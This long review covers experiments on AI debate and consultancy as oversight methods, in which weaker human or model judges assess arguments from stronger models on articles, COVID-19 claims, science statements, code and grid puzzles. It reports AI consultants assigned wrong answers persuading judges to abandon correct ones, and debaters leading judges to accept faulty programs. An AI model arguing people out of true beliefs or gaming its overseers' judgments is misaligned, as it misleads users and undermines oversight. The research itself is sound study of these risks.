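Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. Both debaters write at the same time, so a one-round debate consists of two opening statements, and neither side answers the other. Rebuttals therefore had no detectable benefit, although exposing an opponent's errors is supposed to be the main strength of debate. Khan and colleagues had found the same on stories, and thought the opening statements might already be enough to settle the question. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also reports that its debates worked as well without rebuttals. All of these debaters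 were untrained, and trained ones might make better use of the extra rounds.

Letting the debater choose the best of four drafts also made no substantial difference. Letting one debater see the other's latest argument before replying didn't either, even though it gave that debater the last word.

The team then ran single-round debates between five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, one of which chose from four drafts. It used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which rank players by whom they beat, as in chess. With Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, stronger debaters led to more accurate judgments when an article was hidden from the judge. On the text-only sets with nothing hidden, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less between debaters. Debaters had an advantage when arguing for the correct answer, especially on those sets, but the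 advantage was not clearly larger for stronger debaters. Improving the debaters therefore seemed least promising on the questions where debate had made judges less accurate.

Prompting judges to reason about the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments before choosing made them less accurate or had no significant effect. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that a weak judge that works through a problem itself pays less attention to the better reasoning of a stronger model.

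If so, reasoning first should make the judge in consultancy reject more correct consultants, but also protect it from wrong ones. Separate accuracy figures for the two cases would test this, but the team reported the effect of reasoning only on overall accuracy. The result may not apply to newer models, since many of them have had extensive training in reasoning before they answer, and none of the four judges had.

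### When the consultant chooses its own answer

For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing consultancies, keeping only those in which the consultant defended the answer that Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. That answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% of image questions.

Judges followed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy was high when it had chosen correctly and low when it had not. A judge that does this can't improve on the consultant's accuracy, and it does worse the more often it rejects the consultant's answers. If the consultant is right on 84% of questions and the judge follows it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, the judge scores about 70%, because most of the answers it rejects are correct.

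Because of this behaviour, a consultant trained to convince this judge would be rewarded as much for wrong answers as for correct ones, and the team warned that training could then reinforce its mistakes. Roger's proposal for open consultancy relies on judges finding the truth more convincing than falsehood, but these judges did not.

Open debate exposed errors better than open consultancy. In its existing debates, the team labelled as the protagonist whichever debater defended the answer Gemini Pro 1.5 would have chosen. Judges were much more accurate with a wrong protagonist than with a wrong open consultant, but somewhat less accurate with a correct protagonist than with a correct open consultant.

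The second effect weighed more in total accuracy because the model was right on 84% of questions. A judge that loses one point of accuracy on the model's correct choices must gain more than five points on its wrong choices to make up for it. In the final version of the paper, Kenton and colleagues report that when no article was hidden, the strongest judge was about as accurate with open debate as with open consultancy, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy. When an article was hidden, open consultancy was more accurate. A developer who mainly wants to catch a model's errors might still prefer open debate, accepting somewhat lower total accuracy.

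Because the experiment reused old transcripts, the judge was still told that the consultant might be arguing for either the correct or the incorrect answer, and the consultant was still told that winning mattered more than complete honesty. This differs somewhat from a person consulting an AI they trust. A judge who knew that the consultant had chosen its own answer, and was usually right, might have followed it more often.

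The selection of questions also helps explain why judges caught so few of the open consultant's errors. Judges were less accurate when an open consultant chose a wrong answer than when a consultant was assigned one, although the instructions and the model were the same. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemini Pro 1.5 made its own mistakes on harder than average questions, whereas the assigned wrong answers covered easy questions too. Judges often know enough to reject wrong advice on an easy question. An open consultant seldom gets those questions wrong, so most of its bad advice comes on questions the judge knows little about.

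## COVID-19 claims judged by people with strong beliefs

The judges in the DeepMind experiments were models, and the team reported only their total accuracy. Rahman and colleagues recruited people who already had opinions about COVID-19 and recorded each person's answer before any AI argued with them, so their results show how many correct answers people gave up, as well as whether total accuracy rose or fell.

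The main experiment had 68 participants, all English speakers in the United States, who judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream beliefs on matters such as where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work, and half were sceptical of those beliefs. They took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote the arguments and cited sources for them, with no information about the person it was addressing.

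### Debate raised accuracy and consultancy lowered it

The accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate. Sceptical judges became more accurate under both protocols.

Rahman and colleagues' main result is that mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. Compared with answering alone, debate raised mainstream judges' accuracy by only 6.9 points. Consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points, which accounts for most of the rest of the 15.2-point difference.

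Sceptical judges seem to have been slightly less accurate than mainstream judges at the start, but more accurate after consultancy. Accuracy after debate was 70.1% across both groups. If each group took part in about half of the sessions, sceptics must have scored about 69% with debate and 64% with consultancy, compared with 56% for mainstream judges with consultancy.

The difference between mainstream judges and sceptics could be due to chance. In a statistical model that allowed for each person judging several claims, the odds of a correct judgment after consultancy were 0.70 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptics, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.10. After debate, the ratio was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71). A direct test of whether the effect of belief depended on the protocol was also inconclusive (p = 0.13). The evidence that debate and consultancy had different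 effects on mainstream judges is much stronger than the evidence that mainstream judges are easier to mislead than sceptics.

### Nearly all the difference came from lost answers

When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, only 49.3% of judges kept it. The figure was 39.5% among mainstream judges, which implies about 60% among sceptics.

Rahman and colleagues' record of answer changes also gives overall loss and correction rates for mainstream judges, which combine sessions where the consultant was right with sessions where it was wrong.

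| Mainstream judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before help | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct answers lost (l) | about 36% | about 13% |
| Wrong answers corrected (c) | about 42% | about 43% |
| Correct after help | 55.9% | 71.1% |
| Break-even accuracy (p*) | about 54% | about 76% |

Mainstream judges did better with debate than with a consultant because they kept more of the answers they already had right. In every 100 sessions, they corrected about 15 wrong answers with either protocol, but they gave up about 23 correct answers with a consultant and only about 8 with a debate.

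Every debate includes an argument against the correct answer, but only half of the consultancies do. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer about 60% of the time when a consultant argued against it, compared with about 13% of the time when one debater argued against it and another defended it.

In a hypothetical case, a judge correctly rejects the claim that COVID-19 vaccines give no protection against severe illness. An AI consultant assigned to defend the claim could cite studies showing that vaccinated people still catch the virus and that their antibody levels fall within months. Both findings are real, but neither is about severe illness. The judge has to notice this without help in a consultancy, while in a debate the other AI can point it out and cite figures on hospital admissions.

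### Judges believed wrong consultants almost as often as right ones

Mainstream judges were 55.9% accurate with consultants who were right half the time, so they believed right consultants only about 12 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

The loss rates give a rough estimate of how often mainstream judges believed right and wrong consultants, the two figures behind this gap. These judges abandoned 36% of their correct first answers overall and 60.5% of those the consultant opposed. If consultants opposed about half of the correct first answers, the judges abandoned about 12% of those the consultant supported. If they were equally likely to abandon a wrong first answer that the consultant supported, they would have believed about 82% of the right consultants and 71% of the wrong ones.

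Under the same assumptions, consultants who were right and disagreed with a mainstream judge changed the judge's mind about 72% of the time. Debate corrected only about 43% of wrong answers, so a judge who started out wrong would have done better with a consultant who was right. But judges can't know in advance whether their consultant is right, and in this experiment half of the consultants were wrong.

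The result depends heavily on the even split. If mainstream judges kept reacting the same way, an adviser who was right about 64% of the time would have left their accuracy unchanged, and one who was right about 79% of the time would have made them as accurate as debate did. Many AI systems answer factual questions more reliably than that. But an adviser's mistakes may cluster on questions that its users also find hard, as happened in the DeepMind experiments, and users who trust an adviser more may reject fewer of its errors. The experiment shows that people had little protection against a wrong consultant, but not that consulting GPT-4o about COVID-19 would usually make them less accurate.

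### What the rates would mean for a more accurate judge

Mainstream judges' initial accuracy was about nine points above the break-even level for consultancy and about twelve points below the break-even level for debate. The next table applies their loss and correction rates to judges with other initial accuracies.

| Correct alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 69% |
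| 70% | 57% | 74% |
| 80% | 60% | 78% |
| 90% | 62% | 83% |

At these rates, debate would slightly lower the accuracy of a judge who is right 80% of the time alone, and would lower the accuracy of one who is right 90% of the time by about seven percentage points. So although debate helped in the experiment, it may not help experts, or the same people judging easier claims.

A more accurate judge would probably lose a smaller share of its correct answers, so the table isn't a forecast. If debate still corrected 43% of wrong answers, a judge with 80% accuracy before debate would benefit only if it lost fewer than 11% of its correct answers. That is close to the 13% that mainstream judges lost, and a moderately better judge might well achieve it. A judge with 90% accuracy would have to lose fewer than 5%, which is less than half the mainstream judges' rate.

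Consultancy would need to improve much more. If it still corrected 42% of wrong answers, a judge who was 80% accurate alone would have to lose only about 10% of their correct answers, instead of 36%, to be as accurate with consultancy as without it. Since half of the consultants were wrong, this judge could give in to only about a fifth of the consultants who opposed their correct answers, even if they lost none when the consultant agreed with them. Mainstream judges gave in to about three-fifths of the consultants who opposed their correct answers.

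### Strong beliefs, weak first answers

The participants held strong views about the pandemic, but their first answers were not much better than chance. A person can be sure that vaccines work and still not know whether a particular claim about their side effects is true. Many of the correct answers that participants later gave up were therefore probably hunches or partly informed guesses.

Guessing alone does not explain the difference between the protocols. If mainstream judges had guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, then guessed again after the session, they would have lost about 29% of their correct answers. They lost more than this with a consultant and less than half as much with a debate. The comparison is rough because people with strong beliefs rarely guess at random, but it suggests that consultancy did more harm than just making people reconsider, while debate helped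 them keep correct answers they were only partly sure of.

Confidence matters here as well as accuracy. A judge who switches to a wrong answer is probably more likely to look for more information if they remain unsure of it. Rahman and colleagues found that debate led to fewer errors than consultancy and left people better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched their chance of being right. They also concluded that debate reduced harmful reversals of belief and led to better-grounded changes in confidence.

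### How the consultants argued

Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the consultants' and debaters' arguments for a list of persuasion strategies. They counted a strategy only where both models detected it. The most common strategy was presenting conflicting evidence. Emotional appeals, personal stories and attempts to build rapport were rare.

With mainstream judges, the raters found that consultants presented conflicting evidence somewhat less often when they were wrong (48% of cases) than when they were right (56%). Wrong consultants more often offered an alternative explanation (35% against 25%) or encouraged critical thinking (23% against 15%). A person who values open-mindedness might find these arguments hard to resist, because they can raise doubt about an answer without disproving it.

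In debates, conflicting evidence appeared in 67% of cases for both groups of judges. Debaters also pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies more often than consultants did, but in only 7% to 8% of cases. This suggests that the second debater helped mainly by supplying evidence for the other side, and less by exposing flaws in the opponent's logic. The evidence is limited because the counts show only which strategies appeared, not which ones changed anyone's mind, and because one of the two raters was the model that had written the arguments.

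### Model judges as substitutes for people

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with models. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debate, almost the same as the human judges. Some copies of GPT-4o were also given a persona describing a real participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. The personas raised accuracy to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not.

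These final scores don't show whether the personas helped the model keep correct answers or fix wrong ones. The consultancy results are more informative about the risk of losing accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 70.7% with debate but only about 52% with consultancy, a drop of 19 points. A judge that believed right and wrong consultants equally often would score close to that.

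A model judge can score about as well as people while making different mistakes. The team gave model judges the same transcripts that people had read and compared their verdicts. In consultancies, models without personas agreed with the human judge 52.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Personas raised agreement to 64.7%. In debates, agreement was about 68% without personas and 66% with them. A model without a persona would therefore have been almost useless for predicting which consultants would mislead people, and a model with one would still have been wrong about a third of the verdicts.

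### How firm the numbers are

If mainstream judges took part in about half of the sessions, their results come from roughly 220 consultancies and 220 debates. The consultancies would then include about 50 losses and 34 corrections. If losses and corrections were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in ten, so the fall in accuracy below 63.4% is uncertain, though large.

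The difference between the two loss rates is much more certain. Mainstream judges lost about 50 of 140 correct answers with consultants and 18 of 141 with debates. If the sessions were independent, that gap is too wide to be plausibly due to chance. The break-even estimates of 54% and 76% each have a margin of error of roughly eight or nine percentage points.

The true margins of error are wider than these because the sessions were not independent. The 68 people averaged about 13 sessions each, so one unusually trusting participant could account for several losses. People may also have learned during the experiment that a confident consultant could be wrong. If so, their first few sessions would be a better guide to how an unprepared user reacts.

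The study didn't test how often people change their answers when asked again without seeing any arguments, so the arguments may not have caused all of the 13% loss rate in debates. Such changes don't easily explain the gap between the protocols, since people had the same opportunity to reconsider in both. Stating a first answer may also have affected the rates under both protocols.

The loss and correction rates come from COVID-19 claims alone. Rahman and colleagues also tested human judges on claims about climate change. Debate again beat consultancy, but by about 4 points, compared with 10 for COVID-19. People may have firmer knowledge of some contested subjects than of others, and consultants may find more material to defend some wrong answers than others. Either difference could considerably change the rates for mainstream judges.

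These results could also change with a more persuasive AI. If the pattern Khan and colleagues found with stories also holds for contested claims, a model that argues better than GPT-4o would make people give up even more correct answers in consultancy, and the gap between consultancy and debate would grow. But a better debater assigned the wrong side of a question about vaccines could exploit what a judge already half believes, which is harder to do with a story the judge has never read.

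## Science claims on which people gained and some models lost

Carro and colleagues tested people and AI models as judges in the same kinds of debate and consultancy, and recorded each judge's first answer before the arguments began. Their paper appeared in October 2026 as an extended version of one accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. People became more accurate through debate, but most of the models did not. The models started out far more accurate than the people, which could explain part of the difference.

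### The claims and the judges

The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, with ten pairs on each of ten developments such as quantum computers, exoplanets and the 3D printing of organs. In a pair about aviation, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and dropped it as unviable. Each false statement goes with a false general belief, in this case that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

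Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote all the arguments, in three turns of up to 100 words. It had to base each case on the general belief behind the statement it was defending, to keep two debaters from making the same point in different words. In the aviation debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other argued that research had shown reliable supersonic flight was out of reach. A consultant could make the second argument with no opponent to mention Concorde.

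The human judges were non-experts recruited online. Each saw only one debate or consultancy, so they could not learn from earlier sessions, as people in the COVID-19 study might have done. Each model judged almost all the debates twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, so its roughly 200 verdicts cover only about 100 claims. The team's tests treated these verdicts as independent, so the p-values for single models are probably too small. The team also wrote the statements without having experts check them.

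### People kept their correct answers in debates

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues report changes of answer as shares of all judges. Converting these to numbers of people shows that, after debate, 4 of the 38 judges who had been right switched to a wrong answer, and 19 of the 54 who had been wrong switched to the right one. After consultancy, 18 of 41 switched to a wrong answer and 16 of 39 to the right one. The correction rates are similar (35% for debate and 41% for consultancy), but the loss rates are far apart (11% and 44%). Mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims showed the same pattern, with break-even accuracies of 76% for debate and 54% for consultancy, close to the 77% and 48% here. Carro and colleagues' sample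 is so small that each estimate from it could be off by well over ten points, but the large gap in loss rates has now appeared in two separate experiments.

The low starting point accounts for a little of the gain from debate. About half the participants arrived with the false general belief, and they got only 20% of the specific claims right before the debate. After the debate, 23 of the 92 people changed their answers, and accuracy rose by 16 points. It would have risen by about four points even if people had been as likely to abandon a correct answer as a wrong one, because more of the initial answers were wrong than right.

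Two other experiments suggest that a 16-point gain is higher than usual. They were designed to study group discussion, but participants first read a debate and answered alone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one experiment and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 people in the other. Neither rise was significant after correction. Across all 324 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose by about ten points, with a loss rate of 16%, a correction rate of 35% and a break-even accuracy of about 69%.

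Debate only partly corrected false general beliefs. People who started with one were right 44.4% of the time after debate, up from 20% but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The team also asked 89 people about one claim, showed them a debate on it, and then asked about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues see this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, since this group scored about as well as people tested on the claim they had seen debated. But 58.4% wasn't significantly above chance, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

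### Models that began near 85%

Without any belief planted by the researchers, the commercial models already knew most of the answers. The next table sets them beside the people.

| Judge and protocol | Correct before | Correct after | Loss rate (l) | Correction rate (c) | Break-even (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 43.9% | 41% | 48% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 10.5% | 35% | 77% |
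| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 13.6% | 23% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 10.5% | 18% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6.4% | 30% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 1.2% | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6.1% | 63% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% | 100% |

In debates, Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned the same share of its correct answers as people did, but it was worse at correcting its errors. Its high starting accuracy also explains much of its loss. A judge who started at Claude's 85.3% but abandoned correct answers and corrected errors at the human rates would also have lost accuracy, by about four points. A judge who started at people's 41.3% and had Claude's rates would have gained about six.

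People gained 16.3 points from debate and Claude lost 6.3, a gap of 22.6. The difference in starting accuracy accounts for 12 to 20 points of this gap, depending on whether people's or Claude's rates are held fixed. The rest comes from Claude's lower correction rate, which is estimated from only 28 wrong answers.

GPT-5.2 started with almost the same accuracy as Claude and became more accurate. It switched from right to wrong on 2 of the 168 claims it had judged correctly, and corrected 13 of its 30 errors. A high starting accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a gain.

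The evidence that debate harmed the commercial models is weak. Claude's drop in accuracy was not significant in debates (p = .068), although it was in consultancy (p = .041). GPT-5.2's gain was barely significant (p = .044), and the other three models showed no significant change.

The clearest loss came from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% alone to 47.5% in debates. Carro and colleagues don't report how many of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the fall means that at least 34% of the answers it got right alone became wrong. Much of the loss came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. It chose the side argued first about 70% of the time, and slightly more often when that side was wrong.

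Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, also sided with the first argument about 70% of the time, though more often when that argument was right. It scored 83.3% when the true side went first and 42.4% when it went second. Its average fell from 74.4% before the debate to 62.8% after, which was not a significant drop. For these two models, debate seems to have replaced some of their knowledge with a preference for the first speaker.

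### When the researchers planted a belief

The models had so much knowledge that they gave few wrong answers for a debate to correct. The team therefore wrote a general belief, either true or false, into the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One example was the belief that nobody had developed supersonic aircraft. The team told the model to answer from that perspective but allowed it to change its view if the arguments were strong enough.

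| Claude Sonnet 4 | Correct before | Correct after | Loss rate (l) | Correction rate (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, consultancy | 92.0% | 75.0% | 22% | 44% |
| False belief, consultancy | 11.0% | 21.0% | 73% | 20% |
| True belief, debate | 91.4% | 93.4% | 4% | 71% |
| False belief, debate | 13.1% | 8.1% | 88% | 8% |

Averaged over the two beliefs, accuracy changed by less than four points under either protocol, but it moved in opposite directions for the two groups. Consultancy pulled accuracy in both groups towards 50%, as would happen if Claude sometimes deferred to a consultant who was wrong half the time. If consultants argued against half of the 184 correct answers that Claude gave with a true belief, and nearly all its losses came from those cases, Claude gave in to a wrong consultant about 45% of the time.

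Debate pushed each group further towards the belief it had started with. Neither shift in the table is significant on its own, but both were larger when the final question concerned a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy then rose from 88.9% to 96.5% in the group that started with a true belief and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% in the group that started with a false one. Models that read a debate before joining a panel moved in the same directions.

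A difference between the prompts could explain some of this contrast. The final prompt in single-judge debates included the judge's first answer, but the consultancy prompt did not. Kumaran and colleagues found that when advice opposed Gemma 3 12B's answer, the model abandoned it 39.2% of the time if the answer was visible and 85.0% of the time if it was hidden. Claude might therefore have kept more of its correct answers in debate partly because the prompt showed them.

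But seeing their first answers can't explain the losses among judges with a false belief. In debates they gave up 23 of the 26 correct answers they had started with, even though those answers were in the prompt. The pattern also persisted in panels, where the prompts left out the first answer. In panels of three Claude judges, accuracy after reading the debate went from 91.2% to 97.1% with a true belief and from 10.9% to 3.9% with a false one.

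The rule about general beliefs is a better explanation. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so a judge could easily tell which statement matched the belief in its instructions. If its first answer clashed with that belief, the judge could then change the answer to match. On this reading, Claude was following its instructions more consistently rather than being persuaded. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model both to answer from a perspective and to revise it may have caused such conflicts.

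GPT-5.2, the only model with a significant gain in its natural state, polarised even more than Claude. Debate raised its accuracy from 86.4% to 99.5% when its background belief was true and lowered it from 16.7% to 5.6% when the belief was false. The model may use debates mainly to find the answer that fits its existing belief, which works well as long as that belief is true.

Other models gave up a false belief more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o from 17.7% to 26.8%. Among the small open models, Qwen2.5-7B did worst. The team also gave it a demographic persona and adjusted its internal activations to strengthen the false belief. With all these methods combined, debate reduced its accuracy from 30.7% to 4.1%.

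### Is the difference really between people and models?

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their human judges knew little about the topics, whereas the models had probably been trained on the facts. This explanation doesn't depend on the judge being human. The COVID-19 results don't either, since GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B finished within a point of the human judges after debate.

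They also consider the gap in ability between judge and debater as an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the open models may have been too weak to weigh its arguments, much as in the DeepMind experiments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also reports that model judges need a minimum level of capability to benefit. But this explanation doesn't easily fit the human judges, who gained even though the team considered their gap the widest.

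One possible explanation is that knowledge and judgment are separate abilities. A person may know less about supercomputers than Gemma does but be better at comparing two arguments without favouring the one that came first. Debate would then supply the facts, which are all that people lack, but Gemma would still lack the skill to judge the arguments.

The instructions may also have put models at a disadvantage. For the final decision, the team told model judges to use only their earlier belief and the arguments, not general knowledge. People had to avoid outside sources but could use what they already knew. If the models without planted beliefs received the same instructions as the other models, they had to set aside the knowledge that had made them 85% accurate.

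Another difference could have made the models' results look better. They gave their first answer directly but were prompted to reason step by step before their final one. GPT-5.2 might have corrected some of its 13 errors just by reasoning for longer.

Experiments could distinguish these explanations. One could give models questions about discoveries made after their training, so that they start near 50%, and give people with relevant expertise questions they usually get right. If starting accuracy matters most, capable models should gain and the experts should gain little or lose. If the ability to compare arguments matters more, Gemma should do badly even on the new discoveries. Asking models to reconsider with the same instructions but no debate would show how much the prompt alone changes their accuracy. Replacing the Claude debaters with equally strong models from another developer would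 show whether Claude Sonnet 4 has particular trouble with arguments from its own model family.

### Confidence before and after the debate

People who were less sure of their first answer seemed to gain more from debate. Carro and colleagues split judges by confidence at three different cut-offs, and each time the less confident group gained about four points more, but none of these differences was significant (all p > .15).

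The COVID-19 study also suggests this. Rahman and colleagues reported loss and correction rates for three levels of initial confidence. Those rates imply that debate raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for judges whose initial confidence was 40% or less, by 11 points for those between 40% and 70%, and by only one point for those above 70%. The most confident judges were more accurate at the start and corrected a smaller share of their errors (33%, compared with 62% for the least confident). However, the 20-point gain is based on only about 30 sessions.

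People's confidence after a debate partly indicates which of their judgments to trust. In Carro and colleagues' pooled data, 61.3% of people's final judgments were correct. Keeping only those made with at least 75 out of 100 confidence raised accuracy to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy by only one point, to 75.0%, and kept 27.6% of the judgments. This implies that the discarded judgments were about 56% accurate, so someone using this filter would need another way to settle nearly three-quarters of the questions.

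The filter has a weakness even among people. After a debate, those who had started with the false general belief reported slightly higher confidence than those who had started with the true one (69.6 against 66.2), although they were right much less often (44.4% against 70.2%). The filter works even less well after consultancy, which raised average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 without making people more accurate. That was the largest increase in confidence in any of the single-judge experiments with people.

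Model judges' confidence could be misleading when they had a false planted belief. In the panel experiments, a randomly chosen correct answer from these judges had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 10% to 37% of the time, so keeping only confident verdicts would have selected mostly errors. When the planted belief was true, the figure was at least 83%. Agreeing with the planted belief added 10 points to a judge's confidence, while being right added only 3.5.

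## Code and grid puzzles judged better without the arguments

The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments chose between two statements, one of which was always true. But when someone asks an AI for a computer program, every program it offers may be faulty. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments in which models wrote their own solutions to programming tasks and grid puzzles, and a weaker model marked each solution right or wrong. In nearly every condition, the judge was at least as accurate when it saw only the solutions as when it also saw arguments about them. A few months later, Elasky, Nakasako and Naman Goyal found that arguments from a single critic helped some judges.

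### Solving a task and checking a solution

A judge working alone on a programming task has to write a program, while a judge who sees a proposed program only has to decide whether it works. Checking can be much easier, since a single input that produces the wrong output shows that the program fails.

Claude Opus 4.5, a judge in the later study, solved 29% of a set of grid puzzles alone. When it saw solutions from Opus 4.6 without any arguments, it judged 63% of them correctly. The fair baseline for a debate is therefore 63%, not 29%.

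### Two proposers on programming tasks

In each experiment, a weaker model judged arguments from a stronger model in the same family. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini's arguments, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B's. The programming tasks came from BigCodeBench+, the researchers' corrected version of a public benchmark, and automated tests determined which programs were correct. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

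In the two-proposer debate, two copies of the stronger model each wrote a solution, then gave two rounds of speeches. Neither had an assigned side, and the judge could pass both solutions, one or neither. In the matching consultancy, each copy defended its own solution with no exchange between them. The researchers also tested one-solution versions, in which either a consultant defended the solution or a proposer and a critic discussed it.

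The table shows what happened when two copies of GPT-5-mini proposed programs.

| What the judge saw | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy when both were wrong | Verdicts that differed from answer-only judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 30% | Not reported | – |
| Solutions and separate advocacy | 39% | 62% | 4.6% |
| Solutions and debate | 90% | 11% | 21% |

When debate changed a verdict, it made it worse 76% of the time. About 16% of all verdicts got worse and at most 5% improved, so debate lowered the judge's accuracy by at least 11 percentage points. Separate advocacy also gave the judge speeches from both proposers but changed few verdicts. This suggests that the exchange between the debaters caused most of the harm, rather than the amount of argument the judge had to read.

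Both programs were correct in 82% of rounds, so the fall to 11% accuracy affected fewer than a fifth of them. But Elasky and Nakasako argue that oversight matters most in those rounds. A developer who trained a model on the judge's verdicts would reward it for faulty programs, and would have no correct program to compare them with to notice the mistake.

The other experiments showed smaller effects, mostly in the same direction. Debate did worse than the matching consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. With the GPT-5 models on code, answer-only judging was significantly more accurate than either form of debate. On the grid puzzles, answer-only judging matched the best format that included arguments.

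### Did the judge assume that one must be right?

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Under consultancy, the judge hears no opposing debater and stays more sceptical.

The fall from 62% to 11% fits this explanation, but a false positive rate of 90% is too high for it. When both solutions are wrong, a judge that believes exactly one is right will accept one and reject the other, so its false positive rate in those rounds will be 50%. To reach 90% overall, it would have to accept the wrong solution in almost every round where only one was wrong. More likely, the judge often accepted both solutions, and the researchers' preliminary data also suggest that judges tended to do this.

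Debate might encourage this by making both solutions look tested. Suppose two programs crash when given an empty list. The first debater questions how the second's program rounds numbers, the second questions how the first's program sorts names, and both give good replies. Each program now seems to have been checked, although neither debater has mentioned empty lists.

Besides accepting wrong programs, the judge probably rejected some correct ones after hearing objections to them. At most 18% of the programs were wrong, and the judge had already accepted 30% of those without hearing any arguments, so newly accepted wrong programs can make up at most about 13% of verdicts. Debate made about 16% of verdicts worse, which is more than those programs can account for if the figures cover the same rounds.

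Some of the programs scored as wrong may also have been correct. Before running the experiments, the researchers had found broken tests in 171 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Their repairs raised the judge's measured accuracy by 20 to 25 points. A later, more thorough audit of the original benchmark flagged problems in 646 tasks, so the first repair had probably missed many. In one of the original tasks, the instructions specified a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs produced ten dates, and the judge accepted both. The test's answer had nine dates, so both programs were scored as wrong and the judge as mistaken twice.

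The team later blamed faults of this kind for the 90% figure. But faulty tests would make judges look worse under every format, so they explain the gap between 30% and 90% only if debate made judges more likely to accept reasonable programs that the tests rejected. In that case, some of the verdicts counted as worse were better. This remains unsettled because the team dropped both the two-proposer format and the benchmark from its later experiments. Faulty tests also can't explain why debate did no better than answer-only judging on grid puzzles, where a solution is correct only if every cell matches.

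One result on the puzzles hints that debate could improve. With one GPT-5-mini proposer and a critic, the judge was 72.6% accurate when each debater gave the first speech it wrote and 80.1% when the researchers used the highest-scoring of four drafts. The gain came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. With a consultant, the same selection lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 75.0%.

### A critic who was free to agree

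The second study, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, kept the single proposer and the critic. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and explained why. After further speeches from both, the judge marked the solution right or wrong. Because the critic was free to agree, its decision to object was itself evidence for the judge, unlike in the open debates that Kenton and colleagues scored, where the second debater always had to object.

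The researchers scored judges mainly by macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted solutions that are correct and the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well just by accepting everything. A judge who accepted every puzzle solution from Opus 4.6 would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.378.

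Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three of the original five debater-judge pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In June 2026, the team added three pairings on maths problems. The next table uses the scores in *When does debate help a weak judge?* to compare debate with answer-only judging.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solutions only | Debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
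| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.906 | +0.187 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.773 | +0.152 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.833 | +0.172 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.791 | +0.002 |
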